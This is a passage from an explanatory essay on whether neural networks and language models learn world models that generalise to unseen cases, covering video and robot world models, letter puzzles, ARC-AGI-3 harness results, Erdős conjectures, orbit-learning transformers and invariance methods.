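Scale helped more when the test contained familiar objects in new groupings. In Kang and colleagues' test of combinatorial generalisation, a red ball and four other objects, such as jars, bars and grey balls, fall and collide. The researchers trained networks on 6, 30 or 60 of the 70 possible groupings, with 100,000 videos of each grouping, and tested them on the ten held back. Ten people judged whether the generated videos looked physically plausible.

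| Groupings in training | Training videos | Implausible videos, familiar groupings | Implausible videos, new groupings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 600,000 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

These figures are for the 456-million-parameter network. With 60 groupings, a network about a fifth of the size produced implausible videos of new groupings 24% of the time, so network size mattered too.

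The six groupings in the smallest training set already included every pair of object types. A network that had learned how each pair interacts could in principle have predicted the new scenes, but two thirds of the videos from the network trained on this set looked wrong. Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should increase the variety of combinations, not just the amount of data. Their experiment does not fully separate the two, because the number of videos rose tenfold along with the number of groupings. Training on 60 groupings with only 600,000 videos would have been a cleaner test. The judges also relied on first impressions, so a video could pass even if it showed a believable collision with the wrong outcome.

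In simpler scenes, some networks combined events they had seen only separately. One was trained on videos in which either a blue square moved or a red ball bounced off a wall, but never both. It correctly generated a scene with both moving. This ability can be fragile. In another experiment, when the training videos of bounces contained no red ball, the red ball in the generated videos sometimes vanished after a collision near the wall.

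*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations of states and actions in robot world models. Such a model predicts what will happen if the robot takes a given action, and a planning program uses these predictions to choose a sequence of actions. Training data usually come from experts pursuing one goal. In Push-T, for example, the robot must push a T-shaped block into place, so an expert who is far from the block nearly always moves towards it.

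If experts always take the same action in a certain state, a network trained on their behaviour can predict the next state perfectly without using the action. Nam and colleagues tested for this by changing the action while keeping the state fixed, then measuring how much the prediction changed. Predictions changed less in states where the experts' behaviour was most predictable. The networks seemed to be relying partly on what experts usually do instead of on the effects of each action.

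AnyGoal tests this by giving the robot a new goal in the same environment. In Avoid-T, the robot has to move around without touching the block. The individual positions and movements are familiar from Push-T, but many combinations are rare in the training data, such as moving away from the block when already far from it. AnyGoal has eight such tasks, based on four environments, and world models that worked from pictures often did badly on them. Similarly, the taxi networks trained only on shortest paths rarely coped with a wrong turn.

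Nam and colleagues tested whether the pictures were the problem by giving some networks the true positions of the robot and the objects. On tasks that only required moving through free space, including Avoid-T, planning then worked at least as well as on the original task. On tasks that required pushing or gripping, planning got worse, and prediction errors often grew by a factor of ten to a thousand. The failures therefore had at least two sources: reading the state from pictures and predicting contact between objects.

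Nam and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because a movement in free space has the same effect wherever the block is, so a network can learn the effect in one set of situations and reuse it in others. During contact, the effect of a push depends on the positions of both the robot and the block, so a new combination of positions may require predicting an effect that no training example showed. They prove that new combinations need no extrapolation if each part of the next state depends on only a few variables and training covered those variables together. The network must also have learned the correct rule for each part, which good predictions on the training data do not guarantee.

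### Missing structure or poor extrapolation

A network that fails on withheld cases may not have learned the relation that governs the domain, or it may have learned the relation in a form that works only for familiar values. The second can happen because the parts of a network that compute an answer can extrapolate badly, as standard ReLU networks do. Tests that present familiar values in conflicting combinations help to separate these explanations, because they do not require the network to handle values outside the training range.

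Kang and colleagues trained a network on red balls and blue squares, then showed it the first three frames of a video with a blue ball or a red square. In all 1,400 test cases, the network turned the blue ball into a blue square or the red square into a red ball. The researchers compared colour, size, speed and shape in pairs in the same way. When two attributes conflicted, the network preserved colour over size, size over speed, and speed over shape. For example, after training on fast blue balls and slow red ones, it made slow blue balls speed up.

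A network that had learned that objects keep their speed, whatever their colour, would not do this. When all the balls were red, the changes disappeared, so the network could handle the speeds and sizes themselves. It had tied speed to colour because the two occurred together in training. This is good evidence that some of the structure was missing.

The order of preference may reflect how many pixels would have to change. Changing an object's colour alters almost every pixel in it, while turning a ball into a square alters only the edges. Kang and colleagues checked this with balls and rings, which differ in shape by many more pixels than balls and squares do. A red ring sometimes turned into a red ball and sometimes into a blue ring, so colour no longer always took priority. This supports their explanation, although they did not measure the pixel distances precisely.

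In another experiment, Kang and colleagues trained two networks on videos of balls moving at speeds from 2.5 to 4.0. They trained one only on balls moving from left to right, and the other on the same videos plus their mirror images. They then gave both networks slower balls moving to the right. The first network made the balls move too fast, but always in the correct direction. The second sometimes made them reverse. Kang and colleagues infer that the networks imitate the most similar training case, and that they can treat a mirrored video as the best match for a slow ball.

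By speed and direction alone, a ball moving right at 1.0 is closer to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5. Explaining the reversed balls as imitation therefore requires some other measure of similarity, perhaps one based on pixels. The networks also cannot be copying a single video, because they produced correct speeds inside narrow gaps in the training data and combined events from different videos. They seem to blend similar cases, and the attribute tests are stronger evidence for this than the reversed balls.

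The cyclone networks lacked a relation too, but this does not explain their failure. Away from the ground, the winds in a tropical cyclone approximately satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where r is the distance from the centre, Z the height of a surface of equal pressure, V the speed of the circling wind, g the acceleration due to gravity and f a number that represents the effect of the Earth's rotation. The left side represents the inward force due to pressure, and the right side the outward effects of the motion. Sun and colleagues found that the storms in ERA5 obeyed this relation but the forecast storms did not within about 200 kilometres of the centre.

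The forecasts violated one of the main physical relations in the storm data about equally badly whether or not the network had trained on strong storms. A network trained on strong storms therefore forecast them fairly well by drawing on comparable examples, without having learned that relation. Newer models may capture more of the physics. After correcting for errors in the strength of wind and pressure, Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN and GenCast reproduced how the two vary together in ECMWF's data. Both models had trained on strong storms, so this does not show that they would reproduce the relation if those storms were withheld.

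FourCastNet produced strong cyclones when its training data contained examples, so its architecture alone can't explain why it failed on them when they were withheld. But a different architecture or training method might have learned more from the weaker storms. In AnyGoal, the data may not determine what happens in the missing combinations, so even a network that had learned everything in the data could fail on them.

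Most of these results favour the broad-data view. Performance depended on whether training included cases similar in the ways that mattered, and more data of the same kind did little to improve performance outside the training range. Sceptics are right about the video networks, whose predictions broke a simple law even at familiar speeds. The weather evidence is less general because Sun and colleagues withheld one type of extreme from one model, which gives a single forecast instead of an ensemble. They expect other models to have the same limitation because those models learn in much the same way, but repeating the test on newer ones would take a lot of computing. They chose FourCastNet partly because it needs relatively little, and each of their 25 copies still took about a week to train on four specialised processors.

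## Language models and agents on tasks they have not seen

Outsiders can rarely tell which tasks were not in a large language model's training data, because most of that data is private. A model can also succeed at a new task without having learned anything about it beforehand.

Suppose a model trained only on small swings of a pendulum must predict the period for a release at 90 degrees. It may extrapolate from what it learned in training, using its parameters alone. If the prompt lists the periods for releases at 70, 80 and 100 degrees, the model can infer a rule from those examples. If the model controls a real pendulum, it can learn by releasing the weight from various angles and timing the swings.

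A system that gets examples in its prompt, or a pendulum to experiment on, receives data from the part of the domain that its training left out. If it then succeeds, it shows that it learns well from new evidence. That ability also comes from training, but it is different from already knowing how the domain works. Only predictions made without the extra data test whether training gave the system a model of the unseen part.

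### Letter puzzles with a missing combination

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained language models from scratch on strings of letters to control exactly what the models had seen. One operation shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. Another moves the first letter to the end, so ABCD becomes BCDA. Each task names two operations to perform in turn, and the model writes the intermediate string before the answer. Researchers call such written working a *chain of thought*.

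When the test used the same pairs of operations as training, the models got the whole chain right every time. The researchers then excluded from training one of the four possible pairs, which moves the first letter to the end twice. Accuracy on this pair was 0.01%, although training had included the operation as a first step and as a second step.

Nearly all the answers were wrong, although the intermediate strings were all correct. The three training pairs may explain this. Only one began by moving a letter to the end, and its second step was to change the letters. A model could therefore fit every training case by always changing the letters after moving one, whatever the second instruction was. This rule correctly turns ABCD into BCDA, then gives OPQN instead of CDAB. Zhao and colleagues report that their models follow the most similar pair from training. As with the lamp and its three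 switches, two rules fitted all the observed cases, and the models seem to have learned the one the researchers did not intend.

Another test reversed the order of the two operations. The models got every answer right but every intermediate string wrong, an error that scoring only the answers would have missed. They apparently kept to the order they had learned, which happens to give the same answer.

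The models also scored 0% when the test included an operation absent from training. This is weak evidence against them, because the samples do not show what the new instruction means, so no learner could have worked it out. Stronger evidence is that models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four.

The models needed very little extra data to handle the missing combinations. Accuracy rose quickly once about 0.015% of the examples in further training came from the new task, which would be about 70 of the 456,976 examples in a set containing every four-letter string. That is far too few for a model to answer the rest by looking up similar strings, so it must already have learned most of what it needed. The new examples probably just ruled out the wrong way of combining what it had learned. Zhao and colleagues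 instead take the result as further evidence that models depend on similar patterns in their data.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound on the error after a shift:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as the sample grows.

B is the largest possible error on a single case, and Δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of cases. If all the test cases lie outside the training cut, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, which is more than any possible error. The theorem therefore allows total failure on such cases but does not predict it, and the argument against chain of thought depends on the experiments.

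In a reply on his website, Goedecke objects that shifting letters is computation and not reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or notice a mistake. He also thinks the models are too small. The objection about size is now weaker, since Zhao and colleagues report similar behaviour in models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and in two public models, the larger with 14 billion, that they trained further on the puzzles. The objection about reasoning is harder to dismiss, because a model that can try a method, check the result and start again may recover from a wrong rule, and these puzzles gave the models no chance to do that.

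Two operations make only four pairs, so training on three of them does little to make a model learn each operation as a separate, reusable step. The video models also did badly on new groupings of objects until they were trained on many other groupings. The letter puzzles show that written working alone does not produce combinatorial generalisation, but a model trained on hundreds of operations might behave differently.

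### Facts that no training example states

A language model can sometimes infer a fact that its training examples only imply. Treutlein and colleagues tested this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) by training existing models further on scattered clues. In one experiment, each example gave the distance between a known city and a city identified only by a code. After training, a model could name the hidden city as Paris and answer other questions about it, without clues in the prompt and without writing out its reasoning. Models trained on individual coin tosses could tell whether the coin was biased, and models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could define the underlying function and calculate its inverse. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated facts.

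The model is extending what it stored in training, because it has no new evidence when it answers. It also goes beyond the form of the training examples, which were all about distances. A learner that could only imitate similar cases could not have answered a question about what people eat in the coded city.

The model could identify the city from the distances only because its original training had taught it where the known cities are. Each distance places the unknown city on a circle around a known one. Two such circles cross in at most two places, and a third distance usually shows which is right. A network trained on the distances alone might learn how the cities lie relative to one another, but it could not learn that people call one of them Paris.

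Treutlein's result therefore fits the logicians' claim that the missing relation can come from data about something else. It is weaker evidence that training produces knowledge of an unseen domain, because the original training text surely included a great deal about Paris, and the model connected a new name to what it had already learned.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Researchers can also test what a model has learned by changing a familiar rule. In ordinary arithmetic, 38 + 25 is 63, but in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8, it is 64. A person can adapt to base 9 by understanding how carrying works, but not by recalling memorised sums. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on altered versions of 11 tasks. GPT-4 did better than a model with no transferable skill would, but always substantially worse than on the ordinary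 versions.

Researchers then disputed how well language models handle analogies. If abc changes to abd, for example, then ijk should change to ijl, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Critics of earlier claims about language models posed the same kind of problem in a scrambled alphabet. If the alphabet runs m, q, f, t, then mqf should change to mqt. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied with evidence that language models could solve the scrambled versions too.

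GPT-4's results are now mainly of historical interest. The reason for its lower scores is unclear, since people are also slower and less accurate when working in base 9, even when they understand it perfectly. A drop in accuracy suggests that practice with the usual rule matters, but doesn't show that the model lacked the general method.

In other tests, the solver must find the rule. Each task in François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (2019), now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer what turns the first grid of each pair into the second. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the latest version of the test, says both that no prior knowledge helps with these tasks and that they rely on basic assumptions about objects and geometry. The tasks therefore exclude specialised knowledge but still require an inductive bias that people share.

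### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the example grids with games that the player has to learn by playing. The player sees a grid and a set of possible actions but is not told the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, which share basic mechanics but add new objects or constraints.

*VISTA* (2026) explains that a completed level earns full credit if the player uses as many actions as the human baseline, less for using more, and up to 115% for using fewer. An unfinished level earns nothing, and later levels count for more in the overall score. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, drawn from about 500 members of the public playing for the first time.

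When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.50%, according to figures the ARC Prize Foundation revised in April. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. The scores come from different *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal working between moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

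| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Only the Standard figure can be compared with the 0.50%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored on the Standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that similar changes to Sol's memory tripled its score.

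With the better memory and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Its notes, which help explain this result, record where objects are, how they interact and which moves to make next, in a compact notation that Astra made up as it played. One note gives the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction the player faces and that the player is carrying nothing. In a separate test where Astra could write and run programs, it wrote programs to find routes through a maze, fight guards and predict the movements of patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen.

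These notes and programs describe a game's states and how they change, so they amount to a world model. They are easier to interpret than the internal activity of the Othello networks because Astra wrote them in symbols that people can read. A model can write notes without using them, but in the Standard harness the notes were Astra's only record of earlier moves, so it could hardly have done so well without relying on them.

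However, Astra built these models during the game. Its first moves gave it data about that game, and each move was an intervention, the kind of evidence that the observer of the two coins lacked. By the time Astra played efficiently, the game's rules were no longer unseen. The gap between the harnesses supports this interpretation. If Astra had known the rules in advance, losing part of its record of earlier play would probably have hurt its performance less, though even a player who knows the rules needs memory to carry out a long plan.

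The result is clear evidence that Astra learned quickly in a new domain, but much weaker evidence that it already had a model of that domain. Astra must have started with useful expectations about objects, movement and goals, since no system could learn a game in so few moves without them. An experimenter could measure how much it already knew by asking it to predict the effect of a new kind of object before touching it. The official score does not separate what Astra could predict beforehand from what it learned a few moves later.

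Broad training data may account for some of the improvement. Developers could study a set of public games between March and September, and outsiders cannot check how many similar games Astra trained on. Preparing for particular games can make scores misleading. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a harness handmade for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Astra's main results avoid this problem because its harnesses contained no strategies for individual games.

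Some of the difficulty in March may also have had little to do with learning rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games with short strings of text in place of the grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from when every leading system scored below 1% on the original benchmark, cleared every level of all five without instructions. People usually need fewer steps than models, but they lost that advantage in the text versions. The rewritten games cannot match the originals exactly, because some of the puzzles are spatial, but the result suggests that earlier models could infer unfamiliar rules better than their scores implied. The Decoder takes the 97.1% as evidence that perception was not the obstacle. However, a harness made for one game may have handled much of the perception for the model, so the text games seem the better test.

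ARC Prize credits Astra with quickly building causal world models, as the benchmark requires, but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games are small, their rules never change, and the same action in the same state always has the same effect. A few careful trials can therefore establish a rule conclusively, which is seldom possible with traffic or weather.

### Unsolved problems in mathematics

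An unsolved mathematical problem is a task whose answer cannot have been in the training data. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, tested five AI models on 68 conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's many hundreds of problems, chose these as especially interesting and difficult. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. An attempt could use up to $300 of computing and 72 hours.

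GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems within the budget, and the other four models solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the total cost at over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

In one of the additional solutions, Astra disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1931. It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. For 1, 2, 4 and 8, the fraction is 8/16, and for 3, 5, 6 and 7 it is 7/16. Mathematicians had found large sets for which it is about 0.22. Astra proved that it can be as small as anyone likes.

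Astra also disproved what Erdős and two colleagues had suspected in one of the two problems it solved within the budget. In both cases, repeating the expectations in the literature would have led it to the wrong answer. It solved that second problem in all six attempts, and on a first look Adamczewski and Bloom think the solutions contain three distinct arguments, so Astra does not seem to have retrieved the same stored argument each time.

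The failures are harder to interpret because a model may find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean, especially if it needs earlier theorems that nobody has translated. For another Erdős problem, an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model became 1.2 million lines when translated into Lean.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks the set, lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by people or machines by October 29. Many of the solutions appeared in 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased OpenAI model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, so the release does not provide a success rate comparable with Epoch's. Much of the release has also not been independently checked. In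 Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating claims that one agent solved a problem from one prompt as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

People who think that competence requires a world model can reasonably argue that no table of past proofs would solve a problem nobody had solved, and that a system that finds several valid proofs of the same new theorem must have some systematic grasp of how mathematical objects behave. Sceptics can reply that Astra failed on 66 of the 68 conjectures in the official run. They can add that rough rules for choosing the next step, like those behind the language models' arithmetic, could produce exact results if Lean's checker rejected every invalid one. The scores are consistent with both explanations, because they show only which proofs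 passed the checker.

On the broad-data view, the training text may already contain every ingredient of a new theorem. Adamczewski and Bloom say that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that even experts need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. The agent also had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Proving a theorem by combining existing ideas would be combinatorial generalisation, though on a far larger scale than new groupings of falling objects.

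Logicians have the simplest explanation of why a system can find answers here that it has not seen. The axioms and rules of proof are stated in full in the training text and built into Lean, and together they determine whether a proposed proof is valid, however unfamiliar the theorem. An analyst who has the sine rule and the timings of small swings also has only the calculation left to do. In mathematics, people can fail to complete the calculation for 95 years, and completing it is a remarkable achievement, but it is different from discovering the sine rule from small swings alone.

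## Which relations have to be supplied, and how few are enough

An analyst who has the sine rule can work out a pendulum's large swings from its small ones, but few learners get such an exact hint. Planetary orbits are a good test of how much less is enough. One group trained a network that had almost no built-in assumptions about space or motion on orbits, and another group then retried the problem with three assumptions added.

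The orbits also have two well-known explanations. Johannes Kepler described each one as an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force,

F = G m M / r²,

where m and M are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also covers moons, comets and falling stones.

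### Twenty billion tokens of orbits

Vafa and colleagues, whose inductive bias probe found little sign of the board in Othello networks, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, a total of 20 billion tokens. For each system, the network received the positions of the star and its planets at regular intervals and had to predict the next ones. It predicted them almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. When predicting a hundred steps ahead, it had about a thousandth of the squared error that would result from assuming each planet stays where it was last seen.

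The researchers then trained the network a little further to output the force on a planet. For the real solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points on each orbit, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. For 10,000 simulated systems, they used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. The program found a different formula for the network's predictions in each of five samples of systems, and none was Newton's law. It recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of an "oracle", a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

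Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law of gravity for each sample. The formulas suggest instead that the network's predictions followed no law, and that the program summarized them as best it could. One formula makes the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and another to cos(cos(e^m₂)). The planets in these data never have more than a thousandth of the sun's mass, so if the masses are in solar units, whichever of these two formulas contains the planet's mass gives practically the same force for every system.

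### What an orbit tells about a planet's mass

The force test has a problem because a planet's mass cancels out of its acceleration, which is the force on it divided by its mass, or GM/r². A heavy planet and a light one that start with the same position and velocity therefore follow the same orbit. A planet's mass affects motion only through its pull on other bodies. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull between planets, and they describe the star's movement as negligible.

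The orbits therefore contain almost no information about the planets' masses, which vary by a factor of 10,000. Because the force is proportional to the mass, even a physicist who knew Newton's law could not have calculated these forces from the orbits. In the terms used for the logicians' argument, the force is not identifiable from the positions.

Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by adding two force labels from each test orbit to the training examples. For someone who knows the law, one label is enough, because F × r² stays constant along an orbit. If the force is 4 units at a distance of 1, it must be 1 unit at a distance of 2. But the network had to learn a separate constant for each of 1,000 test systems during its extra training, whereas the oracle was given the masses. The oracle's success therefore shows that the task is feasible for a learner that has the masses, but not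 that it is feasible from positions and a few labels. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) uses a similar planetary set-up and has a fairer design, because it includes comparison models that share the same velocities and masses.

The objection does not apply to two of the results. In the test on the real solar system, the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which removes the mass. The remaining task is easy for anyone who knows the law, because the arrow must point at the sun and, for the Earth, its length should stay between about 0.93 and 1. The network still did badly. The researchers also trained a second network on ten million pairs of bodies with similar masses, in which each body visibly moves the other. These orbits do determine both masses, because the relative sizes of the two paths give their ratio and the period gives their sum. The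 formula search on this network's predictions gave m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong. The network's failure is therefore real, although the list of five nonsensical laws is weaker evidence for it than it looks.

### Three assumptions about space and time

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause in how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. The network had to learn the order of the bins from the orbits, and did so imperfectly. The best linear prediction of a coordinate from the symbols' representations reached an R² of only 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network that misplaces points this way can hardly calculate the distances it needs to calculate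 gravity.

Liu and colleagues therefore first supplied the assumption that space is smooth, by giving the network coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. But when the network predicted a long stretch of orbit, each small error fed into the next step, and the planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to correct small errors. With a suitable amount of noise, it predicted better than the networks that used bins, whatever the size of the training set. Without noise, it could do worse than those networks when there was a lot of data, which may be why Vafa and colleagues had found that bins worked better.

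The third assumption was that the immediate past is enough. If the time steps are short, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × present position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration.

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. A network given only the last two positions has to compute the bend, and therefore something equivalent to the force. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. Liu and colleagues trained both versions and used linear probes to look for the force and the ellipse's dimensions and orientation.

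| Positions the network could see | Force, R² of the best probe | Ellipse, R² of the best probe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

So the short memory produced a Newtonian network and the long memory a Keplerian one. Part of the Newtonian result is almost automatic. By the formula above, the horizontal and vertical components of the force are roughly weighted sums of three successive positions, so a linear probe might find them in any network that keeps two positions and predicts the third well. The probes also found the strength of the force, which is better evidence because it is not a weighted sum of positions.

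The Keplerian network was more accurate over long stretches of orbit. Liu and colleagues think this is because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. A developer who chose between the networks by prediction error, as developers usually do, would have chosen the narrower explanation, the one without the force law. Accuracy on familiar orbits therefore does not favour the more general explanation.

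Liu and colleagues also made the problem easier, which complicates the comparison. All their orbits have the same central mass, while the stars in the earlier data range from half the sun's mass to five times it. A network would need at least three positions, rather than two, to work out how strongly a star pulls. Half of the earlier sequences also recorded positions only every six months. A planet at 0.3 times the Earth's distance from a star like the sun goes round in about 60 days, so it completes three orbits between observations, and a two-step memory would be little use.

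Liu and colleagues' probe shows that information about the force is present in their Newtonian network. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network uses this kind of information when it learns a new task, and Liu and colleagues did not repeat that test.

They also did not test either network outside its training conditions. They suggest that a network with the mechanism could predict radically new cases that a curve-fitter could not, but they call this speculation, and there are reasons to doubt it. The training orbits all stay between 0.1 and 3.6 units from the sun. A network that has learned the force over that range may still get it wrong at 10 units, just as a ReLU network that has learned x² near the origin continues it in a straight line. A second star would also make the orbit non-elliptical. Predicting that orbit with Newton's law requires adding the forces from both stars, which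 a network trained on single stars has never had to do.

### What a symmetry adds

Some researchers supply more than Liu and colleagues did by building a symmetry into the network. Space has no preferred direction, so rotating the whole solar system should rotate the forces with it. Suppose a learner divides the plane around a star into 100 distances and 360 directions. With no assumptions, it has to learn the strength and direction of the force at each of 36,000 places. If the law is unchanged by reflection as well as rotation, the force can only point straight towards or away from the star, and its strength depends only on distance. The learner then has 100 numbers to find, and a planet seen in one direction is evidence about the force in all the other directions.

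Lemos and colleagues used this symmetry and Newton's second and third laws of motion in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2023). They trained a graph neural network on about 30 years of real positions of the sun, the planets and the larger moons, without telling it the masses, and recovered the law of gravitation from it. Vafa and colleagues mention this result as a contrast to their own. The network started with most of classical mechanics, so it only had to find how the force depends on mass and distance.

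A symmetry fills in only the part of the domain that it connects to the training data. Orbits seen only in the east determine the forces in the west, but not the forces at distances that no training planet reached. Similarly, someone who has timed a pendulum's small swings to the right can use mirror symmetry to predict its small swings to the left, but not its swing after a release at 90 degrees.

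Two other general facts about the pendulum would help much more. Gravity pulls straight down with the same strength at every point of the arc, and the rod stays straight. Only the part of the pull that lies along the arc speeds up the weight, and simple trigonometry shows that this part is proportional to the sine of the angle, so nobody has to supply the sine rule. Both facts apply to many other objects, and together they determine how the pendulum moves in large swings.

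A built-in assumption can also be wrong for the domain. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025), in *Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard*, trained networks to move a coloured shape on a small grid. Two shapes, two colours and two actions gave eight combinations, and the networks saw four of them in training. Of the other four, three differed from a training combination in one respect, and the fourth differed from every training combination in at least two. The actions shifted the shape along the grid in one version of the task and rotated it in the other.

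The researchers designed one network to copy whole rows and columns of pixels, which suits shifting, and it got every unseen combination right on that task. A transformer got about 40% right on the combinations that differed in one respect, and neither it nor two other standard networks produced a correct picture for the last combination. On the rotation task, the specially designed network also failed on the last combination and only partly solved the other three. Its perfect score on shifting therefore came from its design rather than a general ability to recombine what it had seen. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis argue from its internal activity that, even on shifting, it had not learned separate, reusable features for the shape and the action.

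### Asking for a rule that holds everywhere

Designers can avoid choosing the relation themselves if they have data from several environments, such as different hospitals. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky and colleagues train a network to find a representation of its inputs for which the same final rule is best in every environment. People supply only a label for each example's environment and the assumption that the relation worth learning is the same in all of them.

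Their main example uses handwritten digits coloured red or green. The network has to tell low digits from high ones, but the researchers made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a digit's shape predicts its label only 75% of the time. Colour predicts the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. A network trained in the ordinary way on both sets together relies mainly on colour because it predicts the label better than shape does. In the test environment, where each colour usually goes with the opposite label, this network was right only 17% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Adding the demand for invariance during training raised accuracy to 67%.

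The method works here because colour predicts the label more reliably in one environment than in the other. A red digit justifies 90% confidence in one and 80% in the other, so no single rule based on colour is best in both. A rule based on shape is right 75% of the time in each.

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that this reasoning has narrow limits. In a simple linear setting, the method is reliable only if there are more environments than misleading features. Two environments are enough to expose one misleading colour, but photographs from different places may differ in lighting, background, camera and hundreds of other ways. For non-linear networks, they proved that a rule can come very close to satisfying the demand on the training environments and still behave like an ordinarily trained one when the test data are different enough,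 which is the situation the method was meant for.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had worked with Arjovsky on the original method, then compared it with many others in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Their test suite, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets, each drawn from several environments. When they tuned all the methods with the same care, none beat ordinary training on the pooled data by more than one percentage point on average. Koh and colleagues found similar results on the larger shifts in WILDS.

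Part of the difficulty is that someone must choose each method's settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested the invariance method on coloured digits and averaged its accuracy over three choices of test environment. The average was about 52% when they chose the settings using only the training environments, and about 68% when they used labelled examples from the test environment. Requiring invariance can help, but in this case they needed data from the unseen part of the domain to know how strongly to require it.

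### Changing things on purpose

Environment labels show that something differs between two sets of data, but not what. In an experiment, the learner also knows what the experimenter changed, and that knowledge would have settled the case of the two coins. Data from interventions are attractive because whoever collects them doesn't need to know the law in advance and only has to vary one thing independently of the rest. The random taxi routes in Manhattan had some of this independent variation, but the experts' demonstrations in AnyGoal lacked it.

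Some researchers instead build the form of a causal model into the network, without adding interventions to its training data. Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, add a component that arranges a world model's internal variables in a causal network. They tested it on four simulated domains, including one with three bodies that attract each other. The test changes the position or velocity of one body, and the model must choose which of several candidate futures follows. For one type of network, the component raised the share of correct choices from 11% to 41%. Across eight types, it roughly doubled the score on average.

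These gains are large, but even the better of these two scores means more wrong answers than right ones. When the simulator's true state is available during training, the component can also use it to tie its internal variables to real quantities such as position. Ding and colleagues prove that the component finds the correct arrows, but their proof assumes an exact tie, unlimited data and perfect training. The theorem therefore covers a learner that someone has already told which variables matter, and that knowledge is a good part of a world model.

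### Equations inside a climate model

Climate models offer a practical comparison because some include the laws of motion and others do not. NeuralGCM solves the equations for large-scale air movements and uses a neural network for clouds and other small-scale processes. ACE2 is entirely a neural network. Both were trained on ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather used in the cyclone experiment.

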